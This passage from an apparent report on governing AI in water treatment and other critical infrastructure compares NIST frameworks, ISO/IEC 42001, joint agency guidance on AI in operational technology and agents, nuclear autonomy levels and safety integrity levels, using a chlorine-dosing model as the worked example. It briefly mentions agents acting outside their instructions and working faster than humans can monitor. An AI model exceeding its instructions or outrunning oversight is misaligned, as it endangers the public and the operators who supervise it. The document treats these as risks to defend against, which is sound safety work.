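The draft has also taken longer than NIST expected. The comment period ended on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller initial public draft during the year. In Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), Victoria Pillitteri, a manager at NIST, said she expected the profile "sometime this summer". NIST held three working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, the project page for the *Cyber SI Profile*, as NIST now calls it, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The December 2025 text is good enough to supply questions for a workshop, but a utility should not make it a contract condition yet.

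NIST is also preparing overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. In May, Pillitteri expected a draft for predictive AI in the summer and one for AI agents by early autumn, with final versions by 2027. Use B clearly belongs under predictive AI. Use C calculates a number like a predictive model and then acts on it like an agent, so the utility would probably have to read both overlays.

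### A profile for critical infrastructure

The NIST document most relevant to operators is still only a two-page concept. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced on 7 April 2026 that NIST would adapt its AI framework for critical infrastructure, including OT. *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), names energy, water and transport among the sectors concerned. The profile should help operators choose risk management practices, then state their requirements in a form that developers and suppliers can act on. A utility that bought its dosing model from a vendor needs help stating its requirements at least as much as it needs help choosing practices.

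Sheh and Stanley list deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation as stringent requirements of the sector. Plant operators will recognise them, but each becomes more complicated when applied to use C.

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. A trained model can be deterministic if nobody changes it and it makes no random choices, but it can still give the wrong dose in every flood. Determinism makes a fault easier to reproduce but does not prevent it. The concept note addresses this well in its example of autonomous robots and vehicles with several kinds of sensor, redundant safety systems and "deterministic fail-safe controllers". The predictable part appears to be a separate controller that limits the harm the AI can do. The utility could do the same by letting use C propose a dose and having the PLC reject any dose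 outside fixed limits.

Graceful degradation means losing ability in steps instead of all at once. If the cloudiness sensor failed, use C might limit itself to a narrower range of doses and alert the operator, then hand over to the PLC if another sensor failed. Use C should resemble another of the concept note's examples, an AI optimisation system that degrades "gracefully and transparently" while alerting its human supervisors. Transparency matters because an AI that quietly compensates for a failing sensor seems reliable until it can no longer compensate.

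Fail-safe operation is the hardest of these for a waterworks because it has to keep dosing, whereas a robot can often stop moving. The obvious safe state, the old PLC loop, reads the same chlorine sensor as the AI, so if that sensor fouls and reads low, the old loop will overdose the water too. For this failure, the utility needs either a second sensor or a fixed dose in proportion to the flow, with staff testing samples by hand.

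The concept note does not go into that much detail or explain how an operator would prove that its AI meets the requirements. For example, it mentions "verifiable performance guarantees" for systems that predict and maintain stability, but gives no method for verifying them. It also promises measurable steps for organisations at any level of risk management maturity, but does not define any maturity levels. The finished profile will probably be a set of recommended practices that other bodies could use to build a maturity scale.

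NIST does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. It has invited operators to join a community of interest and give feedback. Its *Concept Note* page offers a mailing list and mentions plans for informal discussions on Slack, but gives no publication date. In ANSI's *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure*, the industrial security specialist Muhammad Ali Khan writes that no single standard yet covers AI risk assessment in OT from end to end. Water utilities could usefully tell NIST about cases like the shared chlorine sensor while the text can still change.

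### Version 2.0, under another name

The main framework is changing too. According to NIST, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment. The accompanying diagram has the same four functions, so work a utility has already organised under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage should still be usable. Version 1.0 remains the one to use until NIST finishes version 2.0.

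One of the requested deletions could affect an outcome that matters for chlorine, though the deletions themselves have little to do with it. In version 1.0, the part of Govern on workforce diversity also contains the outcome on who does what when people and AI share a task. That outcome covers the division of work between use C and the person on shift, so an operator with an AI controller should check that it is kept.

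The draft is titled *SI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, so a manager who searches for "AI RMF 2.0" may miss it. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term President Trump introduced on 29 September 2026 in the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It is now the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being, and *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) discusses the difficulty this creates for governance programmes.

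Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. The federal usage is broad enough to include a model that sets a chlorine dose, so a supplier that advertises "SI" for water treatment may be selling the same product it sold last year.

NIST has changed some names and not others:

- The main framework is "SI" in the draft of version 2.0 and "AI" in version 1.0.
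- The Cyber AI Profile has become the Cyber SI Profile on its project page, but the December 2025 draft keeps its old title.
- The critical infrastructure profile still had "AI" in its name when NIST last updated its page, in April, before the order.
- A draft report on attacks against machine learning, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November, appeared as an "SI Report" with a new series number.

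The day after the order, NIST announced on its programme page that it was updating its communications, but the page still listed the "NIST AI RMF Team" as the contact for questions. Operators can avoid most of the confusion by citing each document's version and date. A contract that requires a vendor to follow "the latest NIST AI framework" was already vague, and now the vendor could dispute which document it means. ISO/IEC 42001 keeps its name, since an American executive order does not bind the international bodies that publish it.

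### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation sets objectives for its AI and checks that it is meeting them. The requirements include an AI policy, a risk assessment, an assessment of how each AI system could affect people and society, internal audits and regular reviews by senior management. An annex lists 38 controls. An organisation can leave out those it does not need, but it must justify each omission in a statement of applicability.

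Certification begins with an audit in two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and examines a sample of records to see whether people follow the documents. A serious failure to meet the standard blocks the certificate until the organisation corrects it, while a minor one usually needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. The certificate lasts three years. The auditor returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system. Before renewing the certificate, the auditor carries out a fuller audit.

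An organisation normally pays a private company to certify it. ANSI notes that accreditation bodies provide a check by assessing the certifiers. Since 2025, a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. A buyer should find out whether an accredited certifier issued a certificate before relying on it.

A certificate is stronger evidence than a self-assessment because someone from outside has looked at the records. If the utility's staff said they review the dosing limits every quarter, an ISO auditor would ask for the last four reviews and might find only two.

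However, the certificate applies to the management system, not to any product. For use C, an auditor would check that the utility had assessed the risk of an overdose using its stated method, chosen safeguards and followed up on them. The auditor would not test the dosing model under flood conditions. A utility could therefore hold a valid certificate and run an unsafe AI controller if it had consistently applied a poor method of assessing risk. A utility that doses its water correctly might also fail the audit because it lacked records.

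A reader of a certificate should first check its scope. The example utility could certify only its customer service department, which uses only the office assistant, and truthfully advertise that it holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification. A vendor's certificate might cover the team that built its sales chatbot but not the team that trains the dosing model. The statement of applicability is also worth requesting because it lists the controls the organisation chose to exclude.

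The annual visits are also better suited to checking a management system than a model. If the vendor retrained the model in use C a week after the audit, the auditor might not return for another year, so the utility's own change approval procedure would have to catch any fault.

### One requirement for use C, four ways

The utility would get something different from each document if it applied them to its dosing model.

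| Document | What the utility would do for use C | What it would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Document the model's limits, test it beyond them, and name who may switch it off | How much risk to tolerate |
| Cybersecurity Framework with the draft Cyber AI Profile | Protect the model, its data and its sensors from tampering, and plan the recovery from an attack | Which tier is enough, and how to handle faults without an attacker |
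| Critical infrastructure profile, if it follows the concept note | Build in fixed limits, stepwise degradation and a fail-safe state | What the safe state is, and how to prove that it works |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Put the treatment works in scope, assess the effect of a wrong dose on residents, and keep records for the auditor | The limits on the dose and the tests of the model |

Neither the NIST framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 specifies a chlorine level, so a water utility that uses an AI model to set chlorine doses has to write its own requirement. It might decide that when the river becomes cloudier than anything in the model's training data, a programmable logic controller (PLC) must take over within a minute and keep the chlorine between 0.5 and 1.5 milligrams per litre. Before the next wet season, engineers could time the handover by feeding the model false cloudiness readings while the PLC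 ignores the model's doses. On the next day of heavy rain, they could check whether the chlorine stays within the required range.

The dated results would be good evidence for the NIST outcome on failing safely. For the Cybersecurity Framework, the utility would repeat the test with readings that an intruder might choose, such as ones that show clear river water during a flood. Those readings would never reach the cloudiness limit that triggers the handover, so the utility would need a second trigger, perhaps a sudden rise in flow. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check that the utility ran the tests it had planned and acted on any failure. But the auditor would probably accept a lower limit of either 0.3 or 0.5 milligrams, provided the utility could show how it chose the number.

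## The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

On 3 December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published 25 pages of guidance on AI in OT with the FBI, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It is the most direct advice for operators whose AI controls equipment. The guidance is for plant owners and operators, and it covers both AI controllers and AI that only gives advice. It is voluntary and has no maturity levels or scoring method. A water utility can assess itself against the guidance, but it has to decide what counts as proof.

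The US Department of Homeland Security had already adopted broader guidelines on 26 April 2024, under an executive order from President Biden, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted DHS's Safety and Security Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators*. SecurityWeek's *CISA rolls out new guidelines to mitigate AI risks* lists the three kinds of risk they covered: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. Using a dosing model not trained on flood conditions would be a design failure. The guidelines had to suit all 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical, and CISA told operators to consider them in light of their own circumstances. The 2025 guidance covers only OT, so it can be more specific.

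### Four principles

The agencies set out four principles. Operators should understand AI, including how it fails and what their staff need to learn about it. They should decide whether a plant needs AI. They should make people accountable for it and test it thoroughly. They should build in oversight and make sure the AI can fail safely.

CISA and ASD's ACSC list ten risks to help operators understand AI, with the likely effects of each on a plant and the measures against it. Some, such as poor training data, are familiar from office AI. Others matter more in a control room, where false alarms from an AI system can distract operators and lead them into mistakes, and operators who rely on AI may forget how to run the equipment without it.

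To illustrate how to decide whether to use AI, the agencies describe an invented operator that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. The operator sets its conditions before buying anything. The AI must reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, its data collection may not use more than 80% of the network's bandwidth, and false alarms must be rare. The example water utility could adapt these conditions for use B in an afternoon. They are less helpful for use C, because the worst outcome the agencies consider in the example is replacing a generator too early. The guidance is most detailed about the kind of AI that can do the least damage, since its other worked example, on monitoring, also concerns predictive maintenance, by a system that can read plant data but not change anything.

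The advice on vendors applies to use C more directly. Operators should be able to switch off AI features in the equipment they buy, and should ask whether it can work without a constant internet connection. A vendor should tell its customers if it discovers that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Vendors commonly disclose security flaws, but this duty would also cover ordinary mistakes. If the maker of the dosing model learned that the model underdosed in muddy water at another plant, it would tell the utility, even though no attacker could exploit the problem. The guidance does not bind the vendor, so the utility should put this duty in the contract.

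The agencies refer operators to frameworks such as NIST's for the risk assessment. They also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that plants require. An operator therefore can't rely on certification alone to assess the risk.

### AI at each level of the plant

CISA and ASD's ACSC use the Purdue model to show where AI is already used, or could be used, in a plant. Their examples range from small classifiers inside controllers to language models in the office.

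| Purdue level | Examples the agencies give | Does the AI act on the process? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | None directly, but sensors supply data for training models | No |
| 1, local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state | Sometimes |
| 2, local supervision | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | No |
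| 3, site-wide supervision | Predictive maintenance, and recommendations to operators | No, a person decides |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant and office data to detect threats | Not usually |

Use B fits level 3. Use C is harder to place because it runs at level 2 and changes the process, while the agencies' only example at level 2 is AI that alerts people. A utility that looked for its dosing model in the table might conclude that the guidance barely covers it, but the relevant advice is in the text on integration and oversight.

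The answer for the business networks is "not usually" because the agencies also place autonomous cyber defence there. An AI system that blocks suspicious traffic could cut the connection between use C and the PLC, even if it doesn't control any pumps. The utility should therefore check whether any action by its AI systems, including those in the office, could affect the plant.

### What AI may decide

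The strongest judgement in the guidance is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. The phrase "almost certainly" leaves room for exceptions without indicating what would justify one.

The concern about reliability applies to AI in general, including use C, which is not a language model. Whether the utility goes against the advice depends on what counts as a safety decision, which the agencies do not define. If the term covers any decision that could hurt someone, every chlorine dose is a safety decision and use C should not set it. If it covers only decisions about when a process has become dangerous, use C may set doses as long as something else determines when to stop it. The narrower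 reading is more practical and matches how plants already separate ordinary control from safety systems. The utility could apply it by having the PLC, not the model, set the maximum permissible dose.

Language models can also influence safety decisions without being connected to any equipment. For example, an operator on the night shift might ask the office assistant (use A) whether a chlorine reading of 1.9 is acceptable, and follow its answer. A written rule that staff look up chlorine limits only in the plant's own procedures would address this risk at almost no cost.

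For AI that acts on a process, the agencies recommend several measures:

- Limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.
- Set thresholds at which the process returns to non-AI operation.
- Provide a fallback to conventional automation or manual control.
- Push data out of the plant network instead of giving AI systems persistent access to it.
- Keep operators' manual skills.
- Test on realistic equipment before using the AI in production.

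The guidance uses the word "limit", which is weaker than "prohibit", but Cybersecurity Dive reported the advice more strictly, as requiring a person to oversee every potentially dangerous action by an AI model. A manager who had read only the news report might switch off use C. The guidance itself allows the utility to keep it running, but the utility should be able to explain why nobody approves each dose and what protects the public instead.

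### When approval comes too late

The agencies recognise a weakness in human oversight and advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". A person who must approve every action may also slow the process too much, or approve a harmful action because the information on the screen is wrong.

Suppose the chlorine sensor fouls, so that every five minutes it reads another 0.1 milligrams per litre too low. Use C responds by raising the dose until the reading is back at 0.8. For simplicity, assume that each increase in the dose immediately raises the chlorine in the treated water by the same amount. All the figures below are in milligrams per litre.

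| Minutes since the fault began | Reading on the screen | Dose set by use C | Actual chlorine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

If the utility's chlorine limit is 1.5, the water exceeds it after 40 minutes, while the screen still shows an ideal 0.8. Requiring approval for each dose would not help. The operator would receive eight requests for small increases, each apparently justified by the sensor, and could approve them all even after checking carefully.

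The agencies suggest using safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes in the state of the plant as triggers for a person to intervene. For example, the PLC might refuse any dose above a threshold of 2.5 unless an operator approves it. It would then block the request at 30 minutes, while the actual chlorine was still at 1.3. Considering one unusual request, with time to test a sample by hand, is a much better use of an operator than approving every dose.

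But a fixed limit can hold the dose too low during a flood. Muddy water uses up more chlorine, so the correct dose may be well above 2.5, and if the operator was slow to approve it, the PLC would be underdosing just when the river carried the most germs. If the utility instead installed a second chlorine sensor and set an alarm for a difference of 0.2 between the two, it would discover the fault after ten minutes at any dose, without capping the dose, which makes a second sensor a better protection against this particular failure than any amount of operator approval.

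In faster processes, a person has no time to review even unusual requests. A control loop that repeats every few milliseconds will complete many cycles before an operator has read the first word of an alarm. The agencies give "latency limitations" as one reason to limit AI control without a human in the loop, but human approval adds delay. If an AI system is too slow for a process, the remedy is to take it out of the fast loop. For example, the AI could suggest a new set point every few minutes, which a person has time to check, while a conventional controller runs the fast loop.

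When nobody is watching, protection depends on measures the equipment carries out by itself: enforced limits, comparisons between independent sensors, and a fallback that starts automatically. The agencies recommend thresholds for returning to non-AI operation but do not specify that the return should be automatic. An operator with an AI controller should require an automatic return and make sure that the fallback doesn't share the fault. The old PLC loop would share it here because it relies on the same sensor.

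Manual skills and incident plans help only after someone has noticed the problem, and logs mostly help to explain it afterwards. Tools that explain an AI system's decisions could even mislead operators. Use C might accurately report that it had raised the dose because of a low chlorine reading, which would reassure the operator even though the water's chlorine was not low. The agencies consider it an open question whether such tools are good enough for OT.

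In one sentence of the guidance, which resembles a step on a maturity scale, the agencies write that software safety thresholds can shift from set points to detecting increasingly sophisticated anomalies as operators' processes mature. At the treatment works, anomaly detection could show that the dose had risen eight times in a row while the river had not changed. The utility should keep its fixed limits when it adds anomaly detection, because software that has learned what is normal from the same data as the dosing model may be equally unprepared for a flood.

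### Guidance on AI agents

Several of the same agencies returned to human approval in 2026. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance on AI agents by six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, but it focuses on agents based on language models in IT environments. It refers readers to the December guidance for AI governance in OT.

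The guidance on agents is stricter than the guidance on OT. Organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. Agents should not carry out high-impact actions without prior human approval, and the people who design or operate an agent, not the agent itself, should decide which actions need approval. Use C isn't built on a language model, so it falls outside the main focus of this guidance. But a vendor might offer the utility an agent that changes the chlorine set point when an operator types a request. Changing the chlorine in a city's water is not low-risk, so the utility should decline the offer or limit the agent to drafting changes for the operator to make.

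ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Among other remedies, they recommend that an agent stop by default in uncertain situations and refer the matter to a person. That is sensible for an office assistant, but an agent at the treatment works has to hand control to the PLC when it stops.

Two of the agencies' other recommendations would suit use C. The first is to introduce an agent in phases, and expand or reduce its autonomy according to its performance. The utility might let the dosing model only suggest doses through one wet season, then let it make small changes by itself, and return it to giving advice if it did badly. The second is to use System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangers in the interactions between parts of a system as well as in individual faults. For each command a controller can give, analysts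 ask how it could cause harm if missing, wrong, badly timed or too long. This analysis would probably have revealed the shared sensor in use C before anybody connected the model to a pump.

Later documents add little for plant operators. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which highly capable agents act outside their instructions. The agencies intend it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but say it may also apply to those that deploy them.

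### Five recommendations as an assessment

A utility can turn the December guidance into an assessment by choosing the recommendations that matter most for a system and deciding what evidence would show that each has been met. For use C, it might choose five and ask someone from outside the treatment works to check them. The findings in the last column are invented, but an assessment could easily find the same things at a utility that takes AI safety fairly seriously.

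| Recommendation | Evidence that would prove it | Finding for use C |
|---|---|---|
| Limit active control without a human in the loop | The PLC's configuration, and a log of blocked doses with the time operators took to respond | The PLC enforces a maximum dose, but nobody records response times |
| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI operation, with a fallback | Written thresholds, and a dated test of each one | The return works when chlorine reads high, but nobody has tried it with a fouled sensor |
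| Push data out and avoid persistent access in | Firewall rules, and a record of a failed attempt to connect from outside | The vendor has a permanent connection for updates |
| Keep manual skills | A record of each operator dosing by hand for a whole shift | Two of eight operators have done so in the past year |
| Test with hardware in the loop | A report naming the model version, the PLC and the conditions tested | The vendor tested the previous version of the model |

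The utility does not fully meet any of the five recommendations, although it could truthfully tell its board that it had acted on nearly all of them. Without the evidence column, staff in a workshop would probably have rated most of them "largely implemented".

The recommendation about data needs adapting for an AI controller. The agencies prefer that the plant send data out to an AI system that has no standing connection back in. Use B can work that way, but use C cannot, because its doses have to reach the PLC. Use C therefore has to run inside the plant network, and the utility should give no one outside that network a standing connection into it. The plant can send the vendor copies of its readings for retraining, and staff can open a temporary, approved connection to install a new version.

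Attacks in 2026 showed why the vendor's permanent connection is the first problem to fix. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that recent cyberattacks affected hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the devices involved should not have been connected to the internet, had default passwords or none, and were on networks that did not separate the plant from everything else. Closing the vendor's connection might take a day. The utility would lose some convenience, but someone would have to approve each update.

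Manual skills will take longer to rebuild. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training operators to check AI output against other sources, including instruments the AI does not use and their own senses. At the treatment works, this means testing water samples by hand and setting the pump from the result. The utility may depend on these skills for days at a time when it falls back to manual control. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. This suggests that many operators who name manual control as their fallback could not rely on it for long, though it doesn't show that AI caused the problem. The utility should therefore record how long its staff can keep dosing by hand, as well as whether they know how.

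In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real control equipment to a computer that simulates the rest of the plant. For use C, the real PLC would receive simulated readings and send its commands to a simulated pump, so the engineers could simulate a flood or a fouled sensor without any risk to the city. The agencies advise starting with simpler tests and moving to production only when the more realistic ones have gone well. They also say that virtual controllers, which are software copies of the real ones, can speed up testing where physical effects do not need modelling. The utility could use them to check thousands of combinations of readings overnight, then run the few worst cases on the real PLC. The PLC runs take longer because the equipment operates at its normal speed, so replaying a three-day flood takes three days.

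Each piece of evidence also needs an expiry condition. A new version of the dosing model makes the hardware test out of date, a new firewall rule makes the connection test out of date, and the record of manual shifts loses value whenever an experienced operator leaves. A fixed annual review would miss most of these changes. The utility could add a line to its change approval form for listing which of the five checks the change affects, and repeat those checks before use C goes back into service.

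## How nuclear regulators and functional safety standards grade AI control

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise against letting AI make safety decisions in a plant, but do not define a safety decision. Nuclear regulators and functional safety engineers ask what happens if a particular system fails, and whether anything could stop the harm in time. The answers determine how much evidence the operator must produce. OWASP also grades individual AI agents, but mainly by who controls them and what they can run.

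### Five levels of autonomy

The five autonomy levels in the NRC's 2023 plan, numbered NUREG-2261, are "notional" and have no legal force. The examples below are illustrations.

| Level | Who decides | Example at a nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0, AI Not Used | People, or fixed rules | A protection system shuts down the reactor when pressure passes a set limit |
| 1, Insight | A person, helped by AI that does not affect safety, security or control of the plant | An assistant finds old engineering documents |
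| 2, Collaboration | A person, who vets and carries out recommendations that could affect safety | Software suggests servicing a cooling pump later, and an engineer decides |
| 3, Operation | The AI, supervised by a person | AI adjusts the flow of water to the steam generators while an operator watches |
| 4, Fully Autonomous | The AI, with nobody supervising | A remote reactor changes its own output and responds to faults |

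According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), the company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant for US plants in August 2026. This assistant could be Level 1, depending on how staff use it. Bye's *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) discusses language models that search reports of past incidents. Engineers can use them offline with little regulatory concern, but if the same software advises operators on duty, it needs the same treatment as any other control room system.

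At the example water utility, use B is at Level 2 if the pumps matter for safety. Use C is at Level 3 while an operator supervises the dosing, and at Level 4 if the treatment works is unattended at night. Changing the staff rota could therefore move use C from Level 3 to Level 4, even if the software stays the same.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes finer distinctions. Its Level 1 covers AI that assists a person, and Level 2 covers AI that works with a person as a team. Level 3 covers advanced automation, which EASA splits according to whether a person can still override the AI. EASA also distinguishes continuous supervision of the AI's actions (Level 2B) from stepping in when an alert sounds (Level 3A). Use C would probably be at 3A, since an operator with a whole treatment works to run does not watch every dose. The NRC's Level 3 covers both arrangements, although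 the second depends entirely on the alarm. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning stopped at Level 2, so little of it applied to a controller like use C.

The NRC's scale also combines an AI system's influence on decisions with the harm it could do. Both increase from Level 1 to Level 2, and only AI at Level 2 or above could affect safety. An AI system that runs the office heating without human approval therefore doesn't fit any level. It is too independent for Level 1, but it couldn't affect safety the way a Level 4 system could.

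NRC staff soon added other considerations. *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration* (Dennis, 2023) lists eight characteristics that may affect how closely the regulator reviews a system, with autonomy and safety significance as separate items. Others include how well people can explain the model's output, whether outsiders could influence the model, and whether it is locked or continuously updated. Dennis also notes that the NRC had not endorsed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a way to meet NRC regulations. A nuclear operator therefore could not assume that a completed NIST profile would satisfy the regulator.

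### Four regions and the time to check

A year later, the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators used a separate axis for harm. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024) plots the significance of a failure against the AI's autonomy, which produces four regions. The paper sets out principles and is not official guidance in any of the three countries.

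| Region | If the AI fails | What the AI does | At the example utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no effect on safety | Informs or recommends | Use A drafting routine letters, and use B on a pump that has a spare |
| 2 | Little or no effect on safety | Acts | AI that runs the office heating |
| 3 | Possibly serious | Informs or recommends | Use B on the only chlorine pump |
| 4 | Possibly serious | Acts | Use C |

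Regions three and four differ in whether somebody can verify the AI's output before it takes effect. In region three there is time, but the check has to be thorough because a missed error could do serious harm. In region four, a person might be able to check the output in principle, but not within a reasonable time. Safety then requires either that the AI work properly or that something more robust limit the damage when it doesn't.

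Suppose a chemist needs 20 minutes to check a dose against a fresh water sample. Use C would change the dose four more times before the result came back, which puts it in region four even with a chemist on duty. If the utility let the model suggest one dose every two hours and waited for the chemist's check, the system would move to region three. The possible harm would be the same, but the utility could realistically catch a mistake. It would also lose much of the benefit of a controller that responds quickly to the river.

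The chart grades each task, so one product can appear in several regions. Use A, the office assistant, is in region one when it drafts a reply about a late bill. When it drafts advice during a boil-water notice, it is in region three if a clerk reads the advice before sending it, and in region four if the advice goes directly to customers. Without grading by task, the utility might have approved the assistant once and never reviewed it again.

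### How a harmless system can add risk

A system's place on the chart is only as reliable as the analysis of what its failure would do. Lee and White describe an AI that analyses maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and decides which tasks the operator can drop. The AI controls nothing, and the turbine is not part of the reactor's protection. But with less maintenance, the turbine may trip, or shut itself down, unnecessarily more often. These trips lead to reactor trips, each of which places a demand on the reactor's safety systems.

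Suppose the turbine trips needlessly once every two years before the AI is introduced and twice a year afterwards. If the protection system fails on one demand in 10,000, the expected interval between failures drops from 20,000 years to 5,000. The risk is four times higher, although the protection system is unchanged and the AI has never sent a command to the plant.

This is hard to notice because maintenance savings appear in the first year, while it may take several years to tell a higher trip rate from bad luck. The water utility could have the same problem if use B led its engineers to service the river pumps less often. More pump failures would cause more sudden changes in flow, and the chlorine cut-off would have to act more often. The utility should count how many times the cut-off acts each month, and review any AI advice on maintenance if the number rises.

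### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety engineers use this kind of arithmetic to decide how reliable a protection system must be. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety-related electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Several industries have their own versions, such as IEC 61513 for nuclear plants and IEC 61511 for refineries, chemical works and other process plants.

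The standard applies to safety functions. At the utility, one such function might be to stop the dosing pump when chlorine passes 1.5 milligrams per litre. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often it may fail dangerously.

| SIL | Function needed at most once a year: chance that it fails when needed | Function needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
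|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Each step between safety integrity levels (SILs) is defined numerically, unlike the steps on a maturity model. For example, SIL 3 allows a tenth of the failures that SIL 2 allows.

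Suppose use C pushes the chlorine towards a dangerous level once every five years, and the utility will accept a dangerous overdose reaching the city once in 2,000 years. The cut-off can then fail at most once in every 400 times it is needed, which requires SIL 2. If a retrained model caused the same situation once a year, the cut-off could fail at most once in every 2,000 times, which requires SIL 3. The utility therefore has to estimate how often the AI will go wrong, even if it does not rely on the AI for safety, because more frequent errors require a more reliable cut-off.

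Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that a controller not built to the safety standard causes dangerous situations less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The rule reflects a long-held view among process engineers, unrelated to AI, that ordinary control systems will eventually fail.

To meet a SIL under IEC 61508, a system needs a low failure rate, and engineers must also follow prescribed methods for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing its software. These requirements become stricter at higher SILs. The standard covers software development because engineers can estimate the rate at which hardware wears out, but a software mistake is present from the start and causes a failure only under certain conditions.

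### Why a learned model is hard to qualify

Those methods depend on a written description of what the program should do in each situation, and on a reviewer being able to trace every part of the program back to a requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data. The utility can require that use C keep chlorine between two limits, but no reviewer can identify the numbers inside the model that make it do so in a flood.

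The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI as a technique for correcting faults and does not recommend that use at SIL 2 or above. This is narrower than a ban on AI in safety systems, but the standard does not list methods an assessor could use to approve a dosing model.

Testing cannot easily fill the gap. SIL 1, the easiest target in the continuous column, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets it, engineers would need about 300,000 hours of operation without such a failure. This would take a single treatment works 34 years, and SIL 2 would take more than 340. A vendor with 34 similar plants could collect the hours for SIL 1 in a year, provided that every plant ran the same version of the model and that their rivers resembled the utility's. Each retrained version would restart the count unless the vendor could show that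 the change did not matter.

Lee and White reach a similar conclusion without a calculation. They write that no method yet exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance for most AI systems because they have too many internal states. Bye contrasts an AI engineer who is satisfied with correct answers 94% of the time with nuclear process control, where failure rates are around one in a million. Bye also distinguishes language models from smaller machine learning models, which can to some extent be checked to see whether they give the same output each time. A dosing model is therefore easier to test than a chatbot, but it still cannot be tested well enough to be given a SIL.

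### AI in the functional safety standards

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC in January 2024, classifies AI in two ways. The first is by how well engineers can assure the technology. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify other methods that make up the difference. For Class III, no known set of methods does so. A dosing formula with a few coefficients that an engineer can check by hand might be Class I, while a small neural network would be Class II only if engineers could identify suitable methods for assuring it. A large language model would be hard to place anywhere but Class III.

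The second is by what the AI does in relation to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A model decides when to stop the dosing pump |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model warns an engineer that the cut-off's sensor is wearing out |
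| B1 and B2 | A tool for developing the safety-related system | A coding assistant helps write the cut-off's program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Use C, whose mistakes make the cut-off act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it can't affect it | Use A on the office network |

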